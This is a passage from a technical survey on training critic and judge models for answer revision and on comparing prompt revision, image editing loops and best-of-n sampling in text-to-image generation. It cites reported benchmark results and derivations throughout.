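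Wang and colleagues call a rationale explanatory if it contains enough information to predict the preference, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the preference. Someone may have picked an edit for its warm light, while the teacher, knowing which edit was picked, attributes the choice to the neat lettering. This kind of mistake may not matter much for prompt revision. If the rejected edit really has crooked letters, they are worth fixing whatever the person's reason was. Invented flaws do more damage, because a student trained on them may learn to make up flaws too.

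### Learning from critiques that people wrote

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's reasons with human ones. The judge compares two written answers, writes a critique and picks a winner. The usual reward for such a judge depends only on whether it picked the right winner. A judge that guesses will be right half the time, and training will then reinforce whatever critique came with a correct guess.

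Li and colleagues measured how often a judge reaches the correct verdict but writes an unreliable critique. They used GPT-5.5 to compare the judge's critiques with human ones, and counted a critique as unreliable if it agreed with the human critique on half or less of the core argument. When a 12B judge was trained without a reward for critique quality, 25.8% of its correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique. Adding that reward lowered the share to 17.1%.

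The reward relies on two helper models that exist only during training. One lists the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and it first learns to do so from 12,000 human critiques. The other checks the judge's critique against the list and marks each point as a match, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these categories, the quality of the critique is

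q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets two of four points right, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. Omitting both of the remaining points would give 4/6, or 0.67, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The judge's reward is 1 + λq if it picks the right winner, where λ sets the weight of the critique score q, and 0 if it picks the wrong one. This way, the judge gets no credit for a plausible critique that supports the wrong answer.

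Another 48,000 pairs come with a preference but no human critique. On these pairs, the model that lists key points continues to learn from a cruder signal, which is whether its list gives higher scores to critiques that reached the right verdict. If all of the judge's attempts at a pair fail, the judge retries one of them with the list of points it missed or misstated, but without the correct answer.

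An earlier method, RM-NLHF, also uses human critiques. It rewards a judge for writing critiques similar to those, and trains a second model to estimate this reward for pairs without a human critique. Li and colleagues object that this reduces a critique to one number, which doesn't identify the point the judge got wrong.

In their own tests on seven benchmarks, a 4B judge averaged 65.9% with the ordinary reward, 66.3% with RM-NLHF and 69.2% with EnGRICH. A 12B judge averaged 67.4% with the ordinary reward, 67.2% with RM-NLHF and 70.3% with EnGRICH.

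Li and colleagues also had two other models use the critiques to revise answers to mathematics, programming and general questions. The answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques than with those of the other judges. Critiques closer to human ones thus also seem more useful for revision, even though this training never rewards a judge for a successful revision.

### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

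Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL, rewards a critique if the generator's next attempt succeeds, whether or not the critique is accurate. The tasks are programming problems, and automatic tests determine success. The frozen generator is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the critic starts as a copy of it. The generator receives its earlier program and the critique, whereas an image generator in the RationalRewards loop receives only a new prompt.

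If y′ is the first program for problem x, c the critique and y the revised program, the critic Q_θ learns to maximise

J(θ) = E[R(y)], with c ∼ Q_θ(c | x, y′) and y ∼ π(y | x, y′, c),

where π is the generator and R(y) is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Few critiques lead to a working program at first, so CTRL begins with a supervised stage that resembles PARROT. CTRL runs the first program and turns the result into a hint, such as an input with its expected and actual outputs. A model uses the hint to write a critique, and the critic then learns to write the same critique without the hint.

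Reinforcement learning follows. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, the generator makes a revision from each, and the tests score the revisions. The advantage of critique i is

A_i = (R(y_i) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. A critique becomes much more likely if its revision passed when most of the others failed. When all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

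The results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, show that a critic's skill at judging programs can differ greatly from its skill at advising how to improve them. The generator alone solves 7.88% of the problems. F1 measures how well the critic distinguishes working programs from faulty ones, and the other columns are percentages of all problems after one revision.

| Critic | F1 for judging | Wrong programs fixed | Working programs broken | Solved after revision |
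|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After supervised training | 68.6 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

Supervised training made the critic a much better judge, but the share of solved problems didn't change. Its critiques helped the generator fix more programs than before, but also led it to break more than a third of the programs that already worked. Reinforcement learning then raised the F1 score by only half a point, but it raised the share of solved problems by 3.4 points, largely because the generator now broke only about one working program in nine.

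The trained critic did as well without test results at inference as an untrained critic did with them. It also helped a stronger generator, raising the share of programming problems GPT-4o solved from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision.

The skill transferred less well to LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent problems. With GPT-4o as the generator, the trained critic reached 33.4% there and the untrained one 35.4%. When the original Qwen generator revised its LiveCodeBench programs with the trained critic, 16.6% of them timed out, compared with 10.5% without a critic. That fits the advice in the substring example, which favors a slower approach that is easy to get right. The reward depends only on whether the program passes, so training does little to favor faster programs among those that pass.

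#### When there are no tests to run

Most requests don't come with automatic tests. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replace them with comparisons. They define the utility of a critique c as the probability that the revised answer y beats the original answer y₀:

CU(c) = P(y ≻ y₀), with y drawn from the generator's revisions after it reads c.

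To estimate this, the generator writes five revisions for each critique. A large Qwen model compares each revision with the original twice, with the order switched to cancel any bias towards the answer in one position. The training target for the critic is

p*(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(CU(c) / β),

where p is the critic before training. Useful critiques become more probable, and β controls how far the critic may move from where it started.

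Yu and colleagues compared this with the more obvious method, in which a model chooses between two critiques and the critic learns to write the kind chosen. GPT-4 compared revised answers with the originals, using a LLaMA-3 critic with 8 billion parameters. The revisions scored 75.8 out of 100 with the untrained critic, 72.9 after training on preferred critiques and 84.3 after training on utility. With four other critics, training on preferred critiques raised the score by zero to ten points, but training on utility always raised it more. On school mathematics problems, the share of correct revised answers with the LLaMA-3 critic was 58.1% without training, 60.8% after training on preferred critiques and 71.0% after training on utility.

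On question answering, human readers preferred the critiques from the model trained on preferred critiques, by 40.0% to 32.5%, but preferred the revised answers that came from the utility-trained critic, by 47.5% to 37.5%. Each task had 40 answers, so these gaps amount to three and four answers. Over all 200 answers, readers preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques by 8.5 points and the resulting revisions by 20.5 points. According to Yu and colleagues, the critic trained on preferred critiques often wrote a more thorough analysis but made vaguer suggestions.

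#### Keeping the critic's judgment sound

A reward that depends only on the revision can also worsen a critic's judgment. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such rewards on school mathematics problems. One gave 1 for a correct revised answer, and another gave the difference in correctness between the revised and original answers. Both made the critic too cautious: the generator turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but it hardly got better at fixing wrong ones. Similar results are expected because the critique can't change the original answer, so subtracting that answer's score makes no difference to what the critic learns on average.

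The remaining reward was 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive, and it fixed more wrong answers but put more correct ones at risk. Each of these rewards made the critic better at recognising either correct or incorrect answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

The caution probably has to do with how often the generator is already right. The 3B generator solved 66% of these problems without help, so a critic that approves of everything gets the reward most of the time. On CodeContests, where the generator solves 8%, the same critic would rarely get it. This may be why Xie and colleagues got good results without a separate reward for judging.

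Xi and colleagues deal with the problem by training in two stages. In stage one, the critic earns a reward only for correctly saying whether the original answer is right. In stage two, the reward becomes

r = r_refine + 0.2 · r_dis,

where r_refine is 1 if the revised answer is correct and r_dis is 1 if the critic's verdict was correct. A penalty keeps the critic close to its stage-one version.

On MATH, a set of harder problems, a 7B generator solved 45.7% alone, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with Critique-RL. The critics' verdicts were accurate 71.4% of the time for CTRL and 85.2% for Critique-RL. Critique-RL's advantage was smaller on AQuA, another mathematics set, where it reached 65.8% against CTRL's 65.0%.

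Critique-RL kept its advantage when an answer key told the critics which answers were wrong, so that only their advice mattered. Training a critic to judge answers therefore seems to improve its advice too, although CTRL's supervised stage showed that one can improve without the other. Xi and colleagues trained the generator to follow critiques on 12,000 examples before freezing it. An ordinary frozen generator without that training might gain less.

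### Imitating a stronger model's critiques

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also aim for critiques that lead to better answers, but they use no reward. GPT-5 writes criteria for each answer, then gives a score, a reason, a concrete suggestion and a rewritten answer for each criterion. Smaller models learn to imitate all of this from about 1.2 million examples. Du and colleagues keep an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agree with GPT-5's score. As with PARROT's filter, agreement on the verdict doesn't show that the reason is true.

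The trained 7B model improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. Without the training, the same model improved 69.5% and made 10.8% worse, so the main benefit was fewer bad revisions. GPT-5 also graded these results, which could favour a model trained to write like GPT-5.

A 4B model trained to write a score, reason, suggestion and new answer improved 73.5% of answers. Removing the reason from the training data lowered this to 60.5%, and removing the suggestion lowered it to 61.6%. A model trained only to rewrite improved 62.4%. The reason and the suggestion were therefore useful only in combination, which is an argument against training a critic on either one alone.

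### What the same training would take for images

CTRL, Critique-RL and the two methods based on critique utility and imitation all work on text. Among the image systems described earlier, PromptLoop is the closest to these methods, but its rewriter produces no critiques.

Training RationalRewards the way CTRL does would mean writing several critiques of each image, generating a new image from each refined request and rewarding the critiques that led to the best results. Eight critiques for each of the 98,000 single-image examples would require about 784,000 new images. At the 1.75 seconds per image in Bhatnagar's set-up, generating them would take roughly 380 GPU-hours, about as many as Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune one generator. Writing and scoring the critiques would take additional time.

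Finding a reliable reward would be harder than paying for the images. Tests can check a revised program, but for most images another judge would have to decide whether the revision is better, and the critic could learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

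## What best-of-n sampling can reach, and when a revised prompt beats another sample

Acting on a critique uses a generator call that could instead draw another image from the old prompt. The value of that extra image depends mostly on how often the old prompt succeeds.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a prompt gives a correct image with probability p, the draws are independent, and the judge always recognises a correct image. All n draws fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so best-of-n succeeds with probability

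1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the train prompt works 40% of the time, six draws give a 95% chance of at least one correct image. If it works 2% of the time, six draws give an 11% chance, sixteen give 28%, and reaching 95% takes 149. Results with a real judge are worse because it sometimes passes over the correct image, and a larger n also gives it more flawed images that it could select by mistake.

A system can also draw one image at a time and stop at the first that passes. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this rewind-and-repeat and shows that it takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the chance that a draw passes. That is 2.5 draws at p = 0.4 and 50 at p = 0.02.

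Prompts differ in difficulty, which makes average results misleading. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the success rate of n draws over a set of prompts as 1 − E[(1 − p)^n], where p is a prompt's chance of success on one draw and E is the average over prompts. If half the prompts have p = 0.8 and the other half p = 0.02, a single draw succeeds 41% of the time. If every prompt had p = 0.41, sixteen draws would almost always include a success, but with this mixture they do so only 64% of the time, and nearly all the failures come from the hard half.

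*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the same effect in language models. On each mathematics problem, failures fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, because some problems had very low success rates.

### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n doesn't change what the generator can produce from a prompt. It only changes how likely each image is to reach the user. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-n returns an image x, assuming that no two images have the same score:

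π_n(x) = F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n

Here F(x) is the probability that one draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula holds because best-of-n selects x if all n draws score at or below x and at least one of them is x.

When each individual image is very unlikely, as with most image generators, best-of-n sampling makes an image that scores above a fraction u of all draws n·u^(n−1) times as likely as in a single draw. With n = 16, the highest-scoring image becomes 16 times as likely and the median image about 2,000 times less likely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n sampling cannot make any output more than n times as likely.

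The Kullback–Leibler divergence sums up the whole shift in one number. To calculate it, one averages the logarithm of n·u^(n−1) over the images that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those images is −1/n, which gives

log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm). Best-of-16 therefore makes the images it returns, on a geometric average, about e^1.84 ≈ 6.3 times as likely as a single draw would. Each further doubling of n adds slightly less than 0.7 nats, and a shift of 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws.

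Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which many papers had used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

A judge that only passes or fails images also moves the distribution less than the bound allows. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the exact distribution for this case. With p = 0.02 and n = 16, each correct image becomes 13.8 times as likely and each wrong one 0.74 times as likely. The divergence is only 0.51 nats, because usually all sixteen images are wrong and the judge has no correct image to select.

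*The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that best-of-n can match a better model only if the original model already gives that model's good outputs enough probability. A revised prompt doesn't have this limit. If it raises the success rate from 2% to 80%, a single generator call is 40 times as likely to succeed, whereas best-of-2 can at most double the original rate. A revision can also make success 40 times less likely, while best-of-n at least returns only images that the user's own prompt could have produced.

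Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-n beats a single draw in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons when the same judge picks the best candidate and makes the comparison. This is because each of the n + 1 candidates is equally likely to be the best, and n of them belong to best-of-n. If ties are rare, best-of-2 therefore wins about 67% of the time. A loop whose second image beats the first in 60% of comparisons has done worse than best-of-2.

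### The break-even condition

Suppose the first image fails and one generator call remains. A redraw succeeds with probability p and a revised prompt with probability p′. For a single prompt, the revision is the better choice exactly when p′ > p. Over many prompts, the gain from revising is

E[(1 − p)(p′ − p)],

where the average is over all prompts and each has its own p and p′. The factor 1 − p is there because only failed prompts get a second attempt. Hard prompts therefore count for more, and a revision that spoils some easy prompts can still be worthwhile.

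The mixture from before shows how much this matters. Half the prompts have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.02. After one failure, the chance that the prompt is a hard one rises from 50% to 83%. A redraw then succeeds with probability

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.15.

Suppose a revised prompt succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt whose first sample failed. That is twice the average success rate of a redraw on those prompts, although a redraw would succeed 80% of the time on the easy ones. Across all prompts, a first sample followed by a revision if it fails succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 50% when the second call is a redraw. These success rates are invented, and the calculation assumes independent draws and a perfect judge.

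Further failures make the case for revising stronger:

| Failures so far | Chance that the prompt is hard | Chance that a redraw succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% |
| 1 | 83% | 15% |
| 2 | 96% | 5% |
| 3 | 99% | 3% |

A weak revision with p′ = 0.1 would be worth trying after two failures but not after one. This favours drawing a few samples before revising the prompt, at least when revisions are unreliable. The method in *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* uses half its budget on the original prompt. It then revises the prompt to emphasise any element missing from more than half of the best images. In its opening example, the prompt asks for a shoe with no laces, and every sample has laces.

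Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, derive a similar condition for language models that switch to another approach partway through a problem. If the model picks approach i with probability π_i and that approach succeeds with probability θ_i, switching after a failure pays when

Σ_i π_i (1 − θ_i)(θ̄_{−i} − θ_i) > 0,

where θ̄_{−i} is the average success rate of the other approaches. The comparison is with trying the same approach again. With two approaches that succeed 80% and 2% of the time, switching helps unless the model already picks the good one more than 83% of the time. Choraria and colleagues didn't test this condition in experiments, because they had no reliable way to tell when a model had really changed its approach.

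The formula assumes the model switches at random, so the model uses only the fact that the previous attempt failed. A critique can also identify what went wrong, and *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) shows how much this can reduce the number of attempts. If a solution has twenty steps and each is right with probability 0.8, the whole solution is right about 1% of the time, and independent sampling needs 87 attempts on average. If the model can reliably find the earliest wrong step, the number of attempts grows only roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

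A prompt with twenty independent requirements poses the same problem for sampling. But the theorem assumes the model keeps the correct steps, whereas a new image generated from a revised prompt can fail requirements the last one met. The theorem therefore applies better to loops that edit the image than to loops that regenerate it. It also assumes the critique correctly locates the error.

### Scores instead of successes

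Many judges give a score, and often the user wants the image with the highest one. If the scores of images from one prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best of n images, in standard deviations above the mean, is a known function of n. The table compares it with a loop in which the revised prompt raises the mean by one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged.

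| Method | Generator calls | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| One revision, always return the second image | 2 | 1.00 |
| One revision with an accept-or-revert gate | 2 | 1.20 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 1.42 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.77 |

With two calls, the gated loop scores higher than best-of-4 but lower than best-of-8. This is also an illustration, and it assumes that the two images' scores are independent, that the judge measures quality without error, and that every prompt gains equally from revision. If the loop keeps the same seed and the scores correlate at 0.5, the gated result drops from 1.20 to 1.08.

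The gate also lowers the improvement a revision needs to beat best-of-2. With a gate, any increase in the mean is enough. Without one, as in RationalRewards, the revision has to raise the mean by 0.56 standard deviations just to match best-of-2, because best-of-2 involves choosing between two images and the loop does not.

Revising and sampling also work well together. Going from eight to sixteen samples of the original prompt adds only 0.34, for a total of 1.77. Drawing the second eight from the revised prompt instead would give at least 2.42.

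### Waiting time

Samples can run in parallel, unlike the rounds of a loop, but this saves time only if there is spare hardware. *SwiftDiffusion* (2024) measured the image generator SDXL on three kinds of GPU and found that doubling the batch size roughly doubled the time. A single image already uses the full computing capacity of a high-end GPU. *Argus* (2025) likewise found that batching doesn't increase the number of images a system can generate per second.

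On one GPU, sixteen samples take about sixteen times as long as one. In Bhatnagar's set-up they take 28.7 seconds, including the time to pick the best. With sixteen GPUs, they would take about 1.8 seconds. A loop with one revision would take about 3.9 seconds on one GPU if the critique takes the 0.4 seconds reported for RationalRewards. Best-of-2 on the same GPU would take 3.6 seconds, so the waiting time is nearly the same when both methods generate two candidates without extra hardware.

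Abandoning weak candidates early can also make sampling faster. Bhatnagar paused all sixteen images at step 16 of 40, had the picker score previews, and finished only the best two. This took 53% of the time of full best-of-16 and was just as accurate, although Bhatnagar chose this setting after seeing the results.

Language models gain more from running in parallel. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a long chain of reasoning with a majority vote over several shorter ones. The long chain used fewer tokens, but the parallel version reached the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. The delay from revising in sequence is at least limited for image loops, because *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* found little gain from many rounds of revision.

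### Measuring how far sampling gets

The probabilities so far were made up. Bhatnagar's *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* measured how often real samples succeed on 398 new GenEval-style prompts, none of which the retrained model had seen in training. Of the prompts, 258 were difficult combinations of objects that the retrained model's reward could recognise, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 used everyday objects that the reward could not recognise.

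Both models made 32 images for every prompt. Bhatnagar counted a prompt as hard if either model got at most 4 of the 32 right. Both models made 128 images for each of the 156 hard prompts. An 8B vision-language model chose among the original model's images by answering one yes/no question about whether each image showed the prompt. It kept the image with the highest probability of "yes".

Two other models judged the images. One was a vision-language model that answered separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The other combined an object detector with GenEval's rules. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it. The main test, which Bhatnagar fixed in advance, was whether best-of-16 from the original model could match one image from the retrained model. Three people who didn't know the study's hypotheses also labelled images for every prompt, without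 being told which model had made them.

The two judges rated a single image correct for 41.2% of the prompts with the original model and 68.0% with the retrained model. With a perfect picker, which uses the judges' verdicts, the original model needed 7.5 images to match the retrained model's single image. With the real picker, it reached only 58.8% with best-of-16 and 60.3% with best-of-32. For 75.6% of the prompts, at least one of the sixteen images was correct, so the picker often chose an incorrect image when a correct one was available.

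#### Results by type of prompt

The average hides large differences between types of prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose image people judged correct in the first of three rounds of labelling.

| Prompt type | Prompts | Best-of-16, original model | One image, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Known objects* | | | |
| Count of five | 18 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Two kinds of object, both counted | 60 | 36.7 | 18.3 |
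| Three objects | 60 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Three objects with colours | 60 | 71.7 | 78.3 |
| Colours and a position | 60 | 48.3 | 85.0 |
| *New objects* | | | |
| One object | 23 | 100.0 | 95.7 |
| Two objects | 25 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Counting | 26 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| One object with a colour | 26 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Position | 19 | 52.6 | 89.5 |
| Two objects with colours | 21 | 90.5 | 90.5 |

The retrained model was 37 points ahead of best-of-16 on both types of prompt that asked for a position. The two were close on most other types, but best-of-16 was 18 points ahead when the prompt gave counts for two kinds of object. A second round of labelling, with new images and a plan fixed beforehand, showed the same pattern.

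In the third round, a person looked through up to eight images from the original model and stopped at the first correct one. On the 319 prompts that didn't specify a position, three images were enough to match one image from the retrained model. On the 79 position prompts, the original model produced a correct image within eight tries only 52% of the time, while the retrained model got 92% right with one image. For 38 of the 79, all eight images were wrong, so even a perfect judge would have had no correct image to pick.

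According to these labels, the first image was wrong for 167 of the 398 prompts. The second image was right for 27 of those, or 16%, which is close to the 15% in the invented mixture. On position prompts, the second image was right after only 3 of 58 failures (5%), compared with 24 of 109 (22%) on the others. By the eighth image, the success rate on all prompts still unsolved had fallen to about 6%.

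So a revised prompt would beat a redraw if it worked more than about one time in twenty for prompts that ask for a position, and more than about one time in five for the other prompts. Bhatnagar tested no revised prompts, so the study doesn't show whether revisions meet these low thresholds.

Sampling rarely or never solved some prompts. The retrained model solved 20 prompts that the original model failed in all 128 attempts, while the reverse happened for 3. Bhatnagar then gave the original model 1,024 attempts at each of the 20, and it solved 10. Of the 10 it still failed, 8 combined a position with odd colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

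Another experiment suggests why positions are hard to fix by sampling. On 33 prompts where retraining had helped a lot, Bhatnagar used the retrained model for the first 8 of the 40 denoising steps and the original model for the rest, which kept 89% of the benefit. The opposite order kept only 30%. The early steps set the coarse layout, and the original model rarely starts with the right one. Its images for a single prompt also tend to look alike. On a standard measure of variety, 32 of them count as only 4.3 clearly different images.

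#### Judges that disagree with people

The result of the main comparison depended on whether people or automatic judges graded the images. Both assessed the same images in the first two rounds of labelling. The table shows the accuracy of best-of-16 minus that of one image from the retrained model, in percentage points.

| Graded by | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 | −6.5 |
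| Both judges must pass the image | −10.1 | −10.1 |
| Detector alone | −10.8 | −10.3 |
| Vision-language model alone | +0.5 | +3.5 |

In the first round, the detector passed 90% of the retrained model's correct images but only 79% of the original model's correct best-of-16 images. Most of the difference came from the detector's colour check, which used the same colour classifier as the reward used to retrain the model. When Bhatnagar substituted a different classifier, the bias against the original model shrank but did not disappear.

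The vision-language judge made the opposite mistake, passing 35% of the wrong best-of-16 images but only 19% of the wrong images from the retrained model. A similar model had already picked each best-of-16 image over fifteen others, so the remaining errors tended to be ones such models miss. A judge from another family and one four times as large had the same problem.

A stronger picker may help. With a 38B picker, the second-round gap was only 2.3 points by human labels, which could be due to chance, but it was still 34 points on position prompts. With another generator, FLUX.1-dev, the overall gap was similar, at 8.1 points by the two judges' scores, but nobody labelled those images.

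The study's prompts use the same templates as the retrained model's training prompts, which may favour that model. But the search through eight images may favour the original model, because a person had up to eight chances to pass a wrong image by mistake. Neither bias seems large enough to explain the gap on position prompts.

The disagreement between judges also matters when comparing sampling with prompt revision. If one vision-language model picks from sixteen samples and another grades the result, the grader will probably miss many of the picker's mistakes. This could make sampling look better than it is, because a loop that chooses between only two images gives the picker fewer chances to select one with a hidden flaw.

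## Revision and sampling compared at equal cost in image generation

If the second image is better than the first, the critique may not be the reason, since another sample from the original prompt could have been just as good. To isolate the effect of revising the prompt, an experiment needs a control in which the judge still decides whether to try again, but the second image is generated from the original prompt with a new seed. If the loop has an accept-or-revert gate, the control needs one too.

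Revision and sampling should get the same number of generator calls, counting the first image. If the revision loop stops early, sampling should get only as many calls as the loop used. The same judge should choose the final image for both methods, since a better judge helps either of them. People, or a model that played no part in the loop, should grade the results.

Experiments on prompt revision rarely meet all these conditions. Wang and colleagues report no best-of-n baseline for RationalRewards, so their results can't show whether its critiques help more than drawing another sample. Jaiswal and colleagues provide the most thorough comparison at equal cost, but their loop mostly edits images.

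### Editing against sampling

Jaiswal and colleagues tested three generators. They gave Qwen-Image, whose weights anyone can download, 16 calls per prompt on the ConceptMix benchmark and 8 on T2I-CompBench. Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 are closed and cost more to run, so they got 12 and 8 calls on a random subset of prompts. The sampling baseline used all its calls on the original prompt, and the same model chose the final image for both methods.

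The loop first generates an image in each parallel stream. A verifier scores each image by answering yes/no questions such as "Is the number of hills exactly 3?" The critic receives the image, these answers, its own earlier instructions and the number of steps left, then chooses one of four actions. All but "stop" apply a short instruction. "Continue" edits the current image, "backtrack" edits the one before it, and "restart" generates a new image from the original prompt plus the instruction.

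In one example, the prompt describes a lively pink flamingo dancing in a rainforest. The critic's instruction is to make the bird more animated, and the editor turns it into a cartoon. The critic backtracks and changes the instruction to have the flamingo spread its wings and dance, which works.

ConceptMix prompts combine up to seven visual concepts, such as a colour, a size, a style or a spatial relation. A prompt counts as solved only if a stronger model finds all of its concepts in the image. The table shows the percentage of prompts solved by sampling and by the loop with two streams.

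| Generator | Method | 1 concept | 3 concepts | 5 concepts | 7 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Sampling | 92.8 | 74.3 | 60.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen-Image | Loop | 96.5 | 87.4 | 78.9 | 66.5 |
| Nano Banana | Sampling | 93.8 | 86.6 | 65.8 | 55.4 |
| Nano Banana | Loop | 93.8 | 87.5 | 71.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-Image-1 | Sampling | 94.2 | 88.1 | 71.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-Image-1 | Loop | 97.7 | 91.1 | 79.5 | 61.9 |

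The loop's lead over sampling in percentage points tends to grow with the number of concepts in a prompt, but so does the number of failures that sampling leaves to fix. The loop reduced those failures by no larger a proportion on complicated prompts than on simple ones. With Qwen-Image, it cut the number of unsolved prompts by about half at one to three concepts and by a third at seven. With GPT-Image-1, the cut shrank from 60% at one concept to 22% at seven, and with Nano Banana it never exceeded about a fifth. The growing lead is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Jaiswal and colleagues' explanation that a single pass can't satisfy many requirements at once.

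On T2I-CompBench, a vision-language model scores each image out of 100. The loop raised Qwen-Image's score from 63.1 to 76.9 on positions in depth, from 82.3 to 89.4 on other positions and from 87.0 to 93.3 on counting. It barely helped with colour and texture. Qwen-Image stayed at 92.6 on colour and fell from 96.2 to 95.8 on texture. Only Nano Banana improved on colour, by 2.3 points. Sampling already scored about 90 or more in both categories, which left little room for improvement. This matches Bhatnagar's finding that extra samples solve most kinds of prompt but rarely correct a position.

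Revision had a much smaller advantage on TIIF-Bench, which tests how well a generator follows detailed instructions. Qwen-Image scored 85.2 with sampling, 85.4 with a single stream of edits and 87.4 with two streams. On basic prompts about relations between objects, the single stream scored 80.5, well below the 88.3 for sampling.

#### How to divide sixteen calls

Jaiswal and colleagues also varied how they split Qwen-Image's calls between rounds and parallel streams. The table shows the percentage of ConceptMix prompts solved, for prompts with five to seven concepts. The one-round column is pure sampling, and the last entry in each row is a single stream.

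| Generator calls | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds | 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3 | | | | |
| 2 | 35.6 | 37.2 | | | |
| 4 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 48.4 | | |
| 8 | 44.8 | 43.9 | 57.6 | 60.0 | |
| 16 | 52.1 | 53.4 | 66.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

With two rounds, the loop did about as well as sampling at every budget, from 0.9 points worse to 1.6 points better. It began to outperform sampling at four rounds. Four sequential calls solved more prompts than eight parallel samples, and eight sequential calls solved more than sixteen parallel samples.

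This is discouraging for a loop like RationalRewards that makes only one repair. However, the critic's instructions here encourage it to build up the image over several edits, for instance by first zooming out to make room for a missing object, and a preparatory edit like that can't help when it is the only one left. Editing also keeps most of what earlier rounds got right, which may be why it continued to help here, whereas *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* found that the gains from revising prompts levelled off quickly.

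The best use of sixteen calls was two streams of eight rounds each, at 69.6%. Its lead over a single stream of sixteen rounds is only 0.4 points on a reduced set of prompts, so it could easily be chance. The order was the same on T2I-CompBench, with 92.6 for two streams, 92.1 for one stream and 87.9 for pure sampling. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that late rounds bring diminishing returns, which makes a second stream a better use of the calls. Two streams of eight rounds also take half as long as one of sixteen if the hardware can run them in parallel.

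#### Checks by people and with other critics

For 150 ConceptMix prompts with five to seven concepts, three people each compared the loop's image with the best parallel sample. They preferred the loop's image 58.7% of the time, which agrees well with the automatic scores. If people always choose the correct image when only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random, a lead of 17 to 19 points in solved prompts gives a preference of 58% or 59%.

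The choice of critic made a moderate difference. On a random subset of ConceptMix, the loop solved 66.3% of prompts with Qwen3-VL-32B as critic, 69.7% with the usual Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72.3% with GPT-5 and 74.0% with Gemini Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades ConceptMix, so the last figure may be a little high. Jaiswal and colleagues do not report how sampling performs with each of these models as judge, though it should also benefit from a better one.

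#### How much of the gain comes from prompt revision

Only one of the four actions, "restart", revises the prompt and generates again. Removing it lowered the solve rate from 69.7% to 67.7%, and removing "backtrack" as well lowered it to 67.3%. The loop therefore keeps nearly all of its advantage when it can only edit the latest image.

For Qwen-Image, the loop uses a second model, Qwen-Image-Edit, that the sampling baseline doesn't use, so part of the gain over sampling may come from the editor's own training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loop also beat sampling with Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1, which both generate and edit images, though by a smaller margin.

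Another experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues comes closer to prompt revision. In Visual Jenga, a system removes the objects in a scene one at a time, and every intermediate picture must be physically plausible. When an edit fails, the system uses the critic's feedback to write a new editing instruction and tries again. In one scene, the editor removed a small ladder but left its shadow, so the next instruction was to remove "the ladder and the shadow it casts".

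Human judges found that GPT-Image-1.5, with up to four edits per step, completed 43 of 56 scenes using this loop and 36 using best-of-4. The seven-scene difference could be due to chance. The loop could also choose a different object to remove next after a failure, so better instructions may not explain the whole difference.

### Redrawing or revising after one failure

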